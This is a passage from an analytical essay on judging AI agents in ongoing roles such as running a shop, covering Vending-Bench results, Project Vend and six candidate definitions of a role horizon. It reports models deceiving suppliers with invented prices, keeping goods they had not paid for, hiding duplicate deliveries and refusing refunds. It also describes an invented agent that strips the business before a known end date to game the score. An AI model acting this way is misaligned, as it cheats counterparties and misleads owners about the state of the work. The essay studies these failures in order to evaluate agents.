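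This makes the score harder to apply to a real shop. An agent that holds back because it suspects a trick might do better with real suppliers, or it might be just as suspicious of them.

Other agents raised their balances in ways an owner would not want. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models deceived suppliers. On day 200 of one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged those lower prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate deliveries, and it refused most refunds. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false price as a lie only if the true one was in the model's context or its reasoning showed it had made the number up.

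An agent can score high without being dishonest. GPT-6 Astra made more money than any of these three and, according to Andon Labs, never lied. But the bank balance is the same whether an agent gains $500 through good purchasing or by not paying refunds it owes.

### Whether longer horizons go with larger balances

Seven models released between mid-2025 and early 2026 give a rough test. The table shows each model's 50% horizon from METR and its Vending-Bench 2 balance, with ranks in brackets.

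| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Final balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (1) | $8,018 (1) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours (2) | $3,591 (5) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min (3) | $4,967 (3) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | about 4 hours (4) | $5,478 (2) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 1 h 53 min (5) | $3,839 (4) |
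| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 h 50 min (6) | $1,999 (6) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 39 min (7) | $574 (7) |

It makes sense to compare ranks rather than the figures themselves. Nguyen and Fithian showed that equal multiples of a horizon aren't equal gains in ability, and there is no reason to expect dollars from one vending machine to be proportional to hours. Spearman's rank correlation uses the difference $d$ between each model's two ranks:

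$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 14}{7 \times 48} = 0.75$$

A value of 1 would mean the two rankings are identical, and 0 would mean they have no tendency to agree. If horizons and balances were unrelated, a correlation of 0.75 or more would occur among seven models about one time in thirty. So models with longer horizons probably tend to have higher balances.

The correlation depends heavily on a few models, though. Leaving out GPT-5.2, which has the second-longest horizon but only the fifth-largest balance, raises it to 0.94. Leaving out Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best and worst on both measures, lowers it to 0.3. The horizons of Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 are only three minutes apart, and swapping their order would lower the correlation across all the models to 0.68. As ErnestScribbler found, individual horizons are much less certain than the trend, and some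 of the horizons used here came from METR's older set of tasks. METR also measured other models in the spring, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and adding them could easily change the result.

A more basic problem is that the seven models fall in the same order by horizon as by release date. Ranking them by release date therefore predicts their balances just as well, with the same correlation of 0.75. For these models, the horizon adds no information about rank beyond the date.

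General progress could produce this correlation even if no skill specific to long tasks mattered to running a business. Each new model tends to have more training and better use of tools, which help with both debugging and ordering drinks. Similarly, a vocabulary test might predict which children can run faster, because older children do better at both.

The record balance in Andon Labs' results has risen by about $822 a month, and a straight line fits the records well. Kinniment and colleagues report that horizons double every 3.6 months, so the record balance has risen by about $3,000 per doubling. This figure only combines two trends over time, so it doesn't mean that an agent with a longer horizon would earn $3,000 more than another agent of the same age.

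A better test would compare models released at about the same time. Of the three new models in the September results, GPT-6 Sol finished far ahead of Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 came last of the three, although it ranks first on GDPval-AA, which scores bounded pieces of professional work. This is only one reversal, but it suggests that producing a deliverable and running the machine are partly separate abilities. Time horizons for these three models, measured on the same tasks, would be more informative about METR's measure than the whole table above.

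### Newer models that earned less

Newer models from the same company sometimes do worse. Claude Opus 4.8 made less than Opus 4.7, which Anthropic's documentation attributes partly to the newer model's weakness against adversarial agents. A model can get better at programming but easier to cheat. In a test with many dishonest suppliers, it could lose more from being cheated than its better programming earns, while METR's time horizon would mostly reflect the programming improvement. METR's time-horizon page had no figure for Opus 4.7 as of its May update, so the table can't include this pair.

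Opus 5.5 also made $1,947 less than Opus 5. This drop is smaller than the margin of error on Opus 5's balance, so it may be mostly luck. Fable 5.1 made less than half as much as Opus 5, and luck is less likely to explain that gap. Grok's result rose from $35 with Grok 4.3 to $10,537 with Grok 4.7, so a few months of development can improve results much more than the average trend suggests.

Exceptions like these don't refute METR, whose horizons are for software work. The table gives an employer some reason to prefer a 2026 model to a 2025 one for running a shop, but little reason to use horizons to choose between models of the same age.

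### A year with a last day

The evaluation treats a simulated year of running a vending machine as one bounded task, though it resembles an ongoing role. The first message the agent receives specifies that only the bank balance after one year will count, not unrealised profits.

This gives the agent a reason to behave differently towards the end. In December, it should stop buying anything it can't sell by the last day, empty the cash from the machine and cut prices to clear the shelves. It gains little from finding a better supplier or keeping its notes in order. It also has little reason to answer refund requests if customers have no time left to cause trouble.

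The original Vending-Bench included unsold stock, valued at cost, in its score, which reduced this incentive. Andon Labs simplified the scoring so that agents would know exactly what to aim for. The change makes results easier to compare, but it removes one of the few ways the score reflected the condition of the business.

Two invented agents show how much this can matter:

| At the end of the year | Careful agent | Stripping agent |
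|---|---|---|
| Bank balance | $12,000 | $12,800 |
| Stock at cost | $1,500 | $0 |
| Refunds owed | $0 | $900 |
| Balance plus stock, minus refunds | $13,500 | $11,900 |

Vending-Bench 2 would rank the stripping agent $800 ahead, but anyone taking over the business would prefer the careful agent's, which is worth $1,600 more. The $1,600 understates the difference because it leaves out the value of having suppliers who will still answer emails in January.

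The known end date probably matters more for some scores than for others. An agent that keeps little stock and pays its debts promptly has almost nothing to strip from the business before the test ends. Agents also don't have to neglect the business at the end, and some may keep serving customers properly out of habit. An owner can't tell from the final balance which kind of agent produced it. Someone could learn more by checking the last month's emails and stock levels, or by continuing the simulation into a second year under a different agent.

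Andon Labs measures much more than METR's tasks do. The agent has to run a business for hundreds of days, most of them long before the end, and its earlier orders, prices and promises affect what happens later. A high balance is therefore good evidence that an agent can keep a simple business going for months. It is weaker evidence that the agent would leave the business in good order, because the score doesn't measure that. Defining success without an end date is a separate problem, which a longer simulation wouldn't solve because it would still end.

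The simulated year can't be placed on METR's scale because, as with any role cut off after a year, the end date doesn't provide a human completion time that reflects difficulty.

### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same kind of work with real customers in Project Vend. In the first phase, in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Under the name Claudius, it chose products, set prices, looked for suppliers and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and did other physical work.

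Claudius lost money. When employees asked for metal cubes as a joke, it bought a large number and sold them at a loss. It gave discounts to Anthropic's staff, although they made up nearly all of its customers, and for a while it told people to pay into an account that didn't exist. It did some of the job competently, finding suppliers of unusual drinks and starting to take advance orders after a customer suggested it. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run such a business.

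The second phase, later in 2025, went much better. Weeks with a loss became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. But Anthropic had changed a lot in the meantime. It moved Claudius to Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, gave it better tools for tracking customers and the cost of stock, and made it check prices and delivery times before promising anything. Anthropic also added a second agent as a manager, but it too was overly generous with discounts. People still did the physical work and sometimes had to resolve problems with customers.

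These changes make it impossible to say how much of the improvement came from better models. Anthropic gave a good deal of credit to the required checks, which would fit the evidence from software projects that regular testing helps agents build on their own earlier work. The result is still useful to an owner because it suggests that an agent can keep a small office shop from losing money if someone designs procedures around its known mistakes. The owner would have to count the time spent on that design as a cost.

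Real customers can also find weaknesses that a simulation doesn't test. Simulated customers can ask for refunds, but an office worker can ask for anything and spend hours persuading the agent. Futurism describes an AI that took over a vending machine with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, purchases that ruined it financially. Futurism contrasts this with Opus 4.6, which averaged just over $8,000 in Vending-Bench 2. Opus 4.6 is a newer model and was tested in an easier setting, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

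### Machines in other offices

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven real machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). One or more agents managed each location and made all the business decisions, including what to stock, when to order, how much to charge and which suppliers to use. Customers could ask for new products or make special orders through Slack.

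An agent could also ask Andon Labs for help with ordering and physical work for a fee, so its accounts include part of the human help it received. Paying someone to fill the machine is an ordinary expense, but paying someone to place an order because the agent can't get through a supplier's checkout page is closer to an intervention, because the agent should be able to do that work itself. Two machines could make the same profit while depending on people to very different degrees.

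Andon Labs has since added a market, a café and a radio station to its real-world projects. The more staff such a business has, the harder it is to judge the agent by the results, because the accounts don't show when employees do some of the agent's upkeep work, such as noticing that the milk is running out and mentioning it.

The customers in these offices were also unusual. They worked in or around AI, knew that an agent ran the machine, and were often more interested in testing it than in buying a drink. This probably made the agents' job harder than it would be in an ordinary office. But such customers may also forgive mistakes that others wouldn't, or buy things from an AI for the novelty.

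### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

In the newest experiment, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models worked without human help, each thinking up and launching five real businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, a browser and email. The agents could create other agents to help. They couldn't send unsolicited messages, had to give refunds easily and deliver within 24 hours, and couldn't sell anything a customer could get just by asking a chatbot.

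The businesses opened on 30 November. They included printed funeral programmes, rush translations and something called Santa Picked Up. After 77 hours, all fifteen had lost money. Adding up the results for each model gives the following:

| Model | Sales | Total loss | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $1,013 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $1,282 | $256 |

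GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything. It was cautious, spending an average of only $65 per business on advertising and refusing to accept some websites' terms of service. An agent that spent none of its $1,000 would have beaten all three models over the 77 hours. In Vending-Bench 2, a daily fee gradually uses up the balance of an agent that does nothing.

The ranking also isn't very informative because, with only five businesses per model, one bad idea can decide the order. Fable 5.2 lost $503 on the funeral programmes alone, and without them its average loss would have been about $128. Fable's 11 sales are perhaps a better sign than Astra's smaller loss, but nobody knows whether they would have led to a profit.

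The agents completed a good deal of bounded work. They came up with ideas, put up fifteen websites and got ready to take payments. A skilled person might need a few hours or days for each, which is well within current horizons. But the businesses had orders from only 12 customers in total, so finishing the launch tasks hadn't produced a working business by the fourth day.

But most new businesses run by people would also lose money in their first three days. They pay for advertising and a website before anyone has heard of them. Ending the experiment at 77 hours counts this spending as a loss and leaves out orders that might arrive the following week. The 77 hours is also calendar time, so it can't be compared with a 27-hour horizon.

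Launching a business is also different from running one. The example shop already has customers, suppliers and products that sell, so an agent that can't start a profitable business in three days might still run the shop well. Many good shop managers have never founded a business.

### Results with nobody to compare

None of these real trials had a person run the same business under the same conditions. Suppose an agent loses $200 in a month running an office vending machine. If a competent person would have made $300, the agent did $500 worse. If a competent person would have lost $400 because the office gives out free snacks, the agent did well. The owner can't tell from the $200 loss alone whether to replace the agent or move the machine.

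Selling metal cubes for less than they cost and sending customers to a payment account that doesn't exist are mistakes whoever makes them, so no comparison is needed to count them as failures. One clear case shows that an agent can fail in this way, and an owner can then set up a check for it. But one case doesn't show how often the failure happens or whether newer models still fail this way.

The second phase of Project Vend shows that agents with the right tools and human support could run small office shops mostly without weekly losses. A horizon of about two hours, which METR measured for Sonnet 4.5, therefore doesn't rule out running a shop for months. The project doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 did the work as well as a part-time employee, or more cheaply once the cost of the people helping it is included.

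Comparing an agent with its own earlier results is more reliable if little else changes. If the same agent runs the same machine for six months and its losses shrink after the owner adds a price check, the check is a plausible cause. Project Vend changed too many things at once to allow this kind of comparison. A better-documented version could have changed the model in one month and the tools in the next. Even then, sales vary with the season, so a good December might be due more to Christmas than to a new model.

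The largest gap in these results is the lack of a comparison with a person. Owners usually want to know whether an agent would do at least as well as the person they would otherwise pay, while taking less of their own time. They rarely need the agent to beat every other agent, and they may not need it to earn $63,000 from a vending machine. Vending-Bench 2 only ranks agents against each other, and the accounts from the real machines don't include a person's results either, so neither can settle whether the agent should have the job.

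## Choosing a definition of a horizon for a role

Thomas Kwa of METR asks whether an AI with a three-year time horizon could replace a person on a three-year project, with the same feedback the person would get from a manager, or could do the person's job entirely alone. Kwa says there is no right answer, because METR's tasks are all self-contained and none involves an extended exchange with a person. Most work that takes people months, however, requires collaboration.

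The choice of definition could matter in practice fairly soon. Kwa and colleagues count 167 working hours to a month, so three years is about 6,000 hours. Reaching that from 27 hours would take 7.8 doublings, or 28 months at the current pace. If the trend continued, employers would read about three-year horizons in spring 2029 without knowing whether the AI still needed a manager. Having a manager makes a large difference, since someone who meets theirs every week gets about 150 chances to be corrected in three years.

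An agent's time in a job isn't enough to define its horizon for the role, because an agent that has run a shop for a year may have lasted that long only because nobody replaced it. Wang and colleagues distinguish the horizon a task requires from the horizon a run realises. A task that needs twenty operations can take eighty if the agent keeps failing and trying again, so a long run is often a sign of error. Some steps in a run also matter more than others. The agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner" took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but the changes that mattered were the only two it made outside itself, to the account's name and a colleague's inbox.

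The required horizon doesn't apply to roles either. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions needed to complete it. An ongoing role is never complete, so it has no horizon in this sense. A role horizon has to measure how long an agent stays competent, or over what span of consequences. There are at least six ways to measure this.

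### One year of logs

To compare them, suppose an agent runs the example shop from 1 January to 31 December, while a newly hired manager runs an identical shop with the same products and the same kinds of customer. All the figures are invented. The monthly profits, before paying for the manager or the agent, are:

| Month | Agent | Manager | Agent's total lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | $2,000 | $1,400 | $600 |
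| February | $2,100 | $1,600 | $1,100 |
| March | $1,900 | $1,800 | $1,200 |
| April | $2,000 | $2,100 | $1,100 |
| May | $2,100 | $2,200 | $1,000 |
| June | $1,900 | $2,200 | $700 |
| July | $2,000 | $2,300 | $400 |
| August | $2,100 | $2,300 | $200 |
| September | $1,900 | $2,300 | –$200 |
| October | $2,000 | $2,300 | –$500 |
| November | $2,100 | $2,900 | –$1,300 |
| December | $1,900 | $3,600 | –$3,000 |

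The owner reviews the agent's work weekly until the end of April, every two weeks until the end of August, and monthly after that, and repairs every fault found. The three periods produce 16, 16 and 24 faults.

Three of these 56 faults are serious, meaning the owner has to take over for at least a day. On 9 March, the agent sends 30 customers' addresses to the wrong company. On 20 July, the owner finds a safety recall notice that the agent has left unanswered. On 28 November, the best-selling Christmas products run out because on 3 September the agent ordered only as much as the shop sells in an ordinary month.

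### Time until a serious failure

The measure closest to METR's is the time at which a serious failure becomes more likely than not. If $S(t)$ is the chance that the agent gets to time $t$ without one, the horizon is the time $T$ at which

$$S(T) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If serious failures arrive at a constant rate $\lambda$, the horizon is $T = \ln 2 / \lambda$, which is Ord's half-life with calendar time in place of task length. Three failures in 365 days give a horizon of 84 days. The average gap between failures is longer, at 122 days, because a few long gaps raise the average. This definition is easy to explain to an owner, and engineers rate machines in much the same way.

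But the horizon depends heavily on which failures the owner counts as serious. If the owner counts all 56 faults, the horizon falls to four and a half days. If the owner counts only failures that cost more than $1,000, the Christmas order is the only one, and the horizon rises to 253 days.

The horizon also depends on whether the owner counts a failure when the agent makes the mistake or when the mistake becomes visible. An owner who calculated the horizon on 31 October would have known of two serious failures and got 105 days. By then the agent had already made the mistake about Christmas, and counting it would have given 70 days. Wang and colleagues found similar delays between errors and visible failures in their agents' runs. A horizon based on visible failures will therefore tend to be too long for any agent whose mistakes take months to show.

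An agent with a true horizon of 84 days would have about a one-in-twenty chance of going a year without a serious failure, which would make its horizon appear infinite.

$S(t)$ also covers only the time up to the first failure, whereas a role continues afterwards. An agent that recovers from its failures within an hour gets the same horizon as one that never recovers, if the two fail equally often.

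### Time between reviews

A measure that includes feedback avoids Kwa's ambiguity. Let $Q(\tau)$ be the agent's performance when a person reviews and corrects its work at intervals of $\tau$, and let $m$ be the lowest acceptable performance. The horizon is the longest interval that is still good enough:

$$\tau^* = \max\{\tau : Q(\tau) \ge m\}$$

An agent that can do the job alone has an infinite $\tau^*$. One that can replace a person under the usual management has a $\tau^*$ at least as long as the time between that person's meetings with their manager.

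Suppose the shop's owner will accept an average of up to three faults waiting at each review. The owner found an average of about one fault at weekly reviews, two at fortnightly reviews and six at monthly reviews, so the longest acceptable interval they tried is two weeks. If new faults had kept arriving at the earlier rate of four a month, the owner would have found four at each monthly review. The extra two may have developed from unrepaired faults, or autumn may be a harder season. The owner can't tell which because they never tried monthly reviews in spring.

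Robotics researchers use a similar measure, the time an operator can ignore a robot before its performance drops below a threshold. They use it to estimate how many robots one person can manage. If a review of the shop takes two hours, a supervisor with a 35-hour week could look after 35 shops like this one, provided nothing urgent came up between reviews. METR's warning about interventions applies too, because less frequent reviews may each take more work.

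The review interval depends on the reviewer as well as the agent. An owner who rewrites the returns procedure after finding a mistake can leave the agent alone for longer than one who only refunds the customer. The interval an owner actually uses also depends on how much they trust the agent. A nervous owner might check every morning on an agent that could have managed alone for two weeks, so records of how often people check their agents don't show how often they need to.

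### The longest task in the role

Employers faced a similar problem with people long before they had AI agents. Elliott Jaques was a consultant to Glacier Metals, a British manufacturer that had recurring pay disputes. He wanted one scale of responsibility for every job, from the shop floor to the boardroom. He argued that the demanding part of any job is the part left to the worker's discretion. Discretion is hard to measure directly, but an employer can measure how long someone uses it before a manager can tell whether they used it well. Jaques called this the time-span of discretion.

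Laner, Grossman and Baker (1969), in *Measurement of Responsibility*, reviewed the method after testing it for 18 months in industrial plants around San Francisco. In its later form, each task has an objective, a time of assignment and a target completion time, and in a role with several tasks under way the time-span is set by the longest:

$$\text{time-span} = \max_i\,(\text{target completion}_i - \text{assignment}_i)$$

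The longest task at the shop is to buy and sell the Christmas range, which the owner assigns on 1 September with a target of 31 December. Jaques measures from assignment to target date, so the role's time-span is four months. METR counts only the labour, which takes a few hours, so by its measure the task is short and looks well within a 27-hour horizon.

Jaques uses the target date, so a slow worker doesn't lengthen a role's time-span, and the required horizon stays separate from the realised one. Laner and colleagues found some evidence that the scale measures something real. Time-spans rise with rank, and people whose jobs differ but have similar time-spans name similar amounts as fair pay. But the fair-pay figures varied a lot among wage earners, and different analysts sometimes got different time-spans for the same job.

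The biggest drawback of using time-span to judge an agent is that it describes the role rather than the agent. The shop's time-span is four months whoever runs it, even an agent that handles Christmas badly. An owner could instead use the longest task the agent has completed acceptably. If that was moving the lamps to a new supplier, assigned on 1 April with a target of 31 May, the agent's figure would be two months.

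Either way, a single task determines the result. Laner and colleagues discuss a plant manager for whom Jaques had found tasks of two, three and five years, all in planning, development and new equipment. They found no task longer than a year and a half in the manager's main work, which was running the plant. The long projects took so little of the manager's time that an interview could easily miss them, which would make the measured time-span 70% too short.

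They also had trouble getting managers to list tasks. Asked what a subordinate did, managers gave answers like "to take care of maintenance" or "to sell our product". They thought of the work as a continuous flow that needed occasional intervention. To get a time-span, the analyst had to convert this ongoing work into tasks with endpoints, such as training a given number of new operators a year to a set standard. Under this method, watching for a rise in returns has no time-span until the owner sets a date for it.

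Jaques's earlier version had no such requirement. It measured how long slightly poor judgement could continue before the manager noticed the shortfall. In one example, a supervisor expects a clerk to check 30 to 35 invoices a day. A clerk who checks 28 or 29 will be 10 to 20 invoices behind after two working weeks, which the supervisor may only just notice. Jaques dropped this version because it was laborious to establish when a manager would notice, but Laner and colleagues considered it the more reliable of the two. It is also useful for thinking about agents, because it measures how long mediocre work can go unnoticed.

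Grossman, one of the three, proposed measuring responsibility in money, as the total resources someone may commit before a manager checks how well they are using them. This measure suits agents better than it suited plant managers, because an agent could spend the month's buying budget in a minute, while the damage a person can do in two weeks is limited. The shop's owner could combine two-week reviews with a limit of, say, $2,000 on what the agent may commit between reviews.

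### Falling behind a person

An employer choosing between an agent and a person may care most about whose results are better, and for how long. If $a_s$ is the agent's result in month $s$ and $h_s$ is the person's, the horizon is the time at which the agent's total first falls below the person's:

$$T = \min\Big\{t : \sum_{s=1}^{t} (a_s - h_s) < 0\Big\}$$

RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems in machine learning, is a precedent for this in METR's test suite. Each problem has graded scores and a fixed rating of eight hours. To fit these problems into the time-horizon calculation, Kwa and colleagues set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. The same approach can work for a role because comparing scores after the same amount of time doesn't require anyone to finish. By repeating the comparison with shorter and longer time budgets,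 an evaluator could find the point at which people overtake an agent.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) makes a related comparison between people using different AI models. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of their own working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot shows another way to use time budgets, by comparing how long two workers take to reach the same result. This gives a finite answer even if neither ever overtakes the other. The pilot doesn't show what either model could do alone.

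In the shop's log, the agent leads in total earnings from January because the manager is still learning the job. Its lead peaks at $1,200 at the end of March and runs out in mid-September, which gives a horizon of eight and a half months. But the manager earns more than the agent in every month from April on. An early lead can therefore extend the horizon by several months in which the agent does worse than the manager.

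The result also depends on who the person is and what they cost. Someone who had run the shop for nine years might have overtaken the agent in the first month. But if the manager is paid $25 an hour for the 63 hours of assigned work, or about $1,575 a month, and the agent costs $200, the agent finishes the year $13,500 ahead after these costs. The log then contains no evidence that the agent's horizon is finite.

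An agent that is at least as good as a person in every month never falls behind, so its horizon on this measure is infinite. Kwa thinks there is a good argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have an infinite time horizon on METR's scale too. If horizons become infinite, they must first grow faster than exponentially, and forecasts are very sensitive to how much faster. Kwa gives the example of the AI Futures timelines model, in which this one assumption can move the arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

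Reinforcement learning has a stricter version of the comparison, called regret, in which the best possible policy takes the person's place. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) defines it as the learner's cumulative shortfall against that policy. The thesis assumes that the best achievable long-run average is the same from every state, so no mistake permanently limits what the learner can earn. Without that assumption, a learner may enter a worse state out of ignorance, and its regret then grows in proportion to time. This can easily happen to a shop. If the agent gets it banned from a large online marketplace in February, the shop may fall further behind every month, however well the agent works afterwards. The date on which the totals cross doesn't show whether this happened or the agent worked poorly for ten months.

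### A steady or declining record

If the worry is that problems build up, the owner can look for a decline in the agent's own results. For work that never ends, researchers often judge an agent by its average reward. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines it as

$$\bar r = \liminf_{T \to \infty}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R_{t+1}\right]$$

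This is the agent's expected long-run reward per step. The lower limit, lim inf, means that if the average never settles, the agent is rated at the low end of its swings.

The usual alternative, discounting, puts more weight on the near future. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) argues that this often makes it a poor fit for continuing tasks. With a discount factor of 0.99 a day, a dollar of profit in early December is worth only 40 cents in early September, when the shop has to buy its Christmas stock. The problem depends mostly on how steep the discounting is. As *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) notes, if the factor is close enough to 1, any policy that is best under discounting also earns the highest average reward.

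An average is a rate, so it needs a further step to become a horizon. One option is the time until the agent's expected monthly result falls below an acceptable level $m$. If the result starts at $r_0$ and falls by $\delta$ a month, this is

$$T = \frac{r_0 - m}{\delta}$$

If an agent starts out earning $2,000 a month and its monthly earnings fall by $50 each month, they will reach a required minimum of $1,500 after ten months. The agent in the log earns exactly $6,000 every quarter, so its rate of decline, $\delta$, is zero and its horizon is infinite. This measure doesn't require comparison with a person, and it would detect the kind of deterioration that Orlanski and colleagues found in agents' code.

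The weakness of the long-run average is that it ignores early losses. *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024) explains that for an ergodic policy, roughly one under which the starting point eventually stops mattering, the average reward is the same from every initial state. A shop that loses $50,000 in its first year and then makes $2,000 a month forever has the same long-run average as one that made $2,000 a month from the start, but its owner may run out of money before the profits begin.

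Steady results aren't always good. The agent's December profits look like those of its other months because it missed the Christmas rush. The manager's profits vary much more, mostly because the manager learns the job and prepares for the busy season.

### The longest delay handled well

The Christmas order suggests a measure of foresight. Let $q(d)$ be the share of the agent's decisions that turn out well, among those whose main consequences arrive after a delay $d$. The horizon is the longest delay up to which this share stays above a chosen level $q_0$:

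$$D^* = \max\{d : q(d') \ge q_0 \text{ for all } d' \le d\}$$

Suppose the owner grades a year of decisions from both shops and gets these results:

| Time until the main consequence | Example | Agent's good decisions | Manager's good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to a day | Replying to a customer | 98% | 97% |
| A day to a week | Choosing a courier | 95% | 94% |
| A week to a month | Reordering a product | 85% | 88% |
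| Two to four months | Buying for Christmas | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

If $q_0$ is 80%, the agent and the manager both have a horizon of one month, although the manager does much better with the longest delays. Decisions about the distant future are hard for everyone, so a fixed pass mark may reflect the difficulty of retail decisions more than the agent's ability. A fairer measure would be the delay at which the agent becomes clearly worse than a competent person. That delay is also somewhere after a month, though ten decisions are too few to be confident.

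Of the six measures, this one most directly concerns what ongoing roles demand and short tasks don't. It also fits Laner and colleagues' observation that when people with several jobs under way divide their time badly between those jobs, the mistake can't show until the longer ones are due.

The owner has to wait just as long to measure it. On 31 December, nobody can grade a November decision that will matter in spring. Many decisions also have several consequences that appear after different delays. A discount can raise sales this week but teach customers to wait for the next one, so the owner has to choose which consequence to grade.

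### Six answers from the same year

Here are the results for the same agent in the same year:

| Measure | Result | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Time until a serious failure | 84 days | From 4.5 to 253 days, depending on what counts as serious |
| Longest acceptable time between reviews | 2 weeks | The reviewer's skill and the number of faults the owner accepts |
| Longest task | 4 months for the role, 2 months for the agent | Missing one long task |
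| Time until the agent falls behind a person | 8.5 months | Infinite after pay, under a month against an expert |
| Time until results decline too far | Infinite | Zero if the minimum is high enough |
| Longest delay handled well | 1 month | The pass mark and a handful of decisions |

All the figures come from the same log, so measurement error doesn't explain the differences between them. The figures could also move in opposite directions as agents improve. A new model that made fewer small mistakes but planned no further ahead could go longer between reviews and still make poor purchases for Christmas. One that planned well but sometimes leaked customers' addresses would handle longer delays, but it would not go longer between serious failures.

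### Long horizon or none

The agent in the log earns $2,000 a month, or 89% of the manager's average of $2,250, and shows no sign of getting worse. If the owner's minimum is $1,500, the agent's earnings will apparently never fall below it, so its horizon is infinite. If the minimum is the manager's average, the agent is below it from the first month, so its horizon is zero. Except for minimums within the agent's ordinary monthly variation, every minimum gives one of these two results, so the horizon amounts to a pass or a fail.

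METR's measure mostly avoids this because longer tasks tend to be harder, so most agents fail more often than not beyond some length. Another month in a shop is harder than the last only if something accumulates, such as unrepaired faults, lost records or a growing range of products. If nothing accumulates, a mediocre agent can cope indefinitely. Its limitation is the quality of its work, which a measure of duration can't capture.

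This agent seems best described as having a long horizon at a low standard. Reporting that it makes about $2,000 a month, with no decline in the first year, is more informative than calling its horizon "infinite" or "zero". Like the clerk who checks 28 invoices a day, a mediocre agent can keep its job for a long time because its shortfall is hard to see. Without the manager's shop for comparison, December would have looked like an ordinary month, and the owner might have blamed the empty shelves on unexpectedly high demand.

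### Choosing a measure for a decision

For staffing, the comparison with a person is the most relevant, provided it includes pay and the owner's own time. In the log, the agent earns less than the manager but costs so much less that it is the better choice. The owner should look at the monthly gap as well as the total, because when the totals cross depends heavily on the first few months.

For supervision, the owner needs the longest acceptable time between reviews, together with a spending limit. Here that means looking in every two weeks.

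Someone assessing risk should start with the time until a serious failure, calculated separately for each level of severity. The address leak in March barely affected the shop's profit, so it would hardly show up in a comparison with the manager or a check for declining results, but a leak like that could lead to a lawsuit. The longest delay handled well also matters, since it indicates how much damage could be coming without anyone knowing.

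The owner can forecast this agent's next year from its average monthly profit and any trend in it, with a correction for Christmas. Forecasting what future models will do requires a measure that stays finite and means the same thing for each new model. The time until an agent falls behind a person is a bad choice because it becomes infinite as soon as the agent catches up. The time until a failure of fixed severity is better, and so is profit under fixed conditions, which Andon Labs tracks with its simulated vending machine.

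Jaques's time-span doesn't settle any of these decisions alone, but it is useful when compared with the longest delay the agent handles well. The role requires judgement over four months, and the agent has shown it over one. That gap shows which work the owner should keep. The agent's poor order cost the shop about $1,900 in November and December, on top of its usual shortfall against the manager. The owner could avoid most of that loss by spending a few hours on the Christmas order, and still leave the rest of the role to the agent.

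One number is therefore not enough. An owner who could have only two might choose the review interval and the longest delay the agent handles well, and use them to decide when to check on the agent and which decisions to keep. Judging whether the agent was worth having would still take a comparison with a person. Kwa's three-year horizon also needs more than one number, because working for three years with a weekly meeting is a different ability from working for three years alone. A figure for either would have to be reported with the amount of feedback it assumes.

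## Measuring an agent in a role

If an owner can't tell from published time horizons whether an agent should run a shop, they have to test it in the role. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), the public evidence is much stronger for agents that complete bounded episodes than for agents that manage obligations over weeks or months. Several recent benchmarks cover parts of the problem, though, and an owner can combine their methods.

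### Write down the standard first

Xu and colleagues specify an ongoing responsibility by its interval, its terms for renewal, and the conditions the agent must maintain. For the example shop, the conditions might be an average profit of at least $1,500 a month, fewer than one serious failure (a takeover of at least a day) a year, and an average of no more than three open faults at the two-weekly reviews. This standard combines several candidate definitions of a role horizon.

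A fixed minimum profit is easy to check, but an agent can pass just because demand for lamps was high that year. Comparing the agent's profit with that of a person in the same role avoids this problem, but somebody has to pay the person. A fixed limit makes more sense for serious failures, since few owners would accept a leak of customers' addresses even if the previous manager had also leaked some.

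The owner should write all this down before the test starts, because someone who defined a serious failure afterwards could get almost any result, as in the invented year of logs.

### Decide what counts as an intervention

In August 2026, a worker at Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco lost their job after being late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna, the agent that runs the shop, had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Andon Labs' staff asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended the dismissal, which people reviewed and carried out.

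Someone who counted only takeovers would find none here, because Luna made the recommendation. But a person noticed the problem first, and noticing is a large part of the upkeep that the test should measure. A hint should therefore count as an intervention. Here is one way to treat the other kinds of help:

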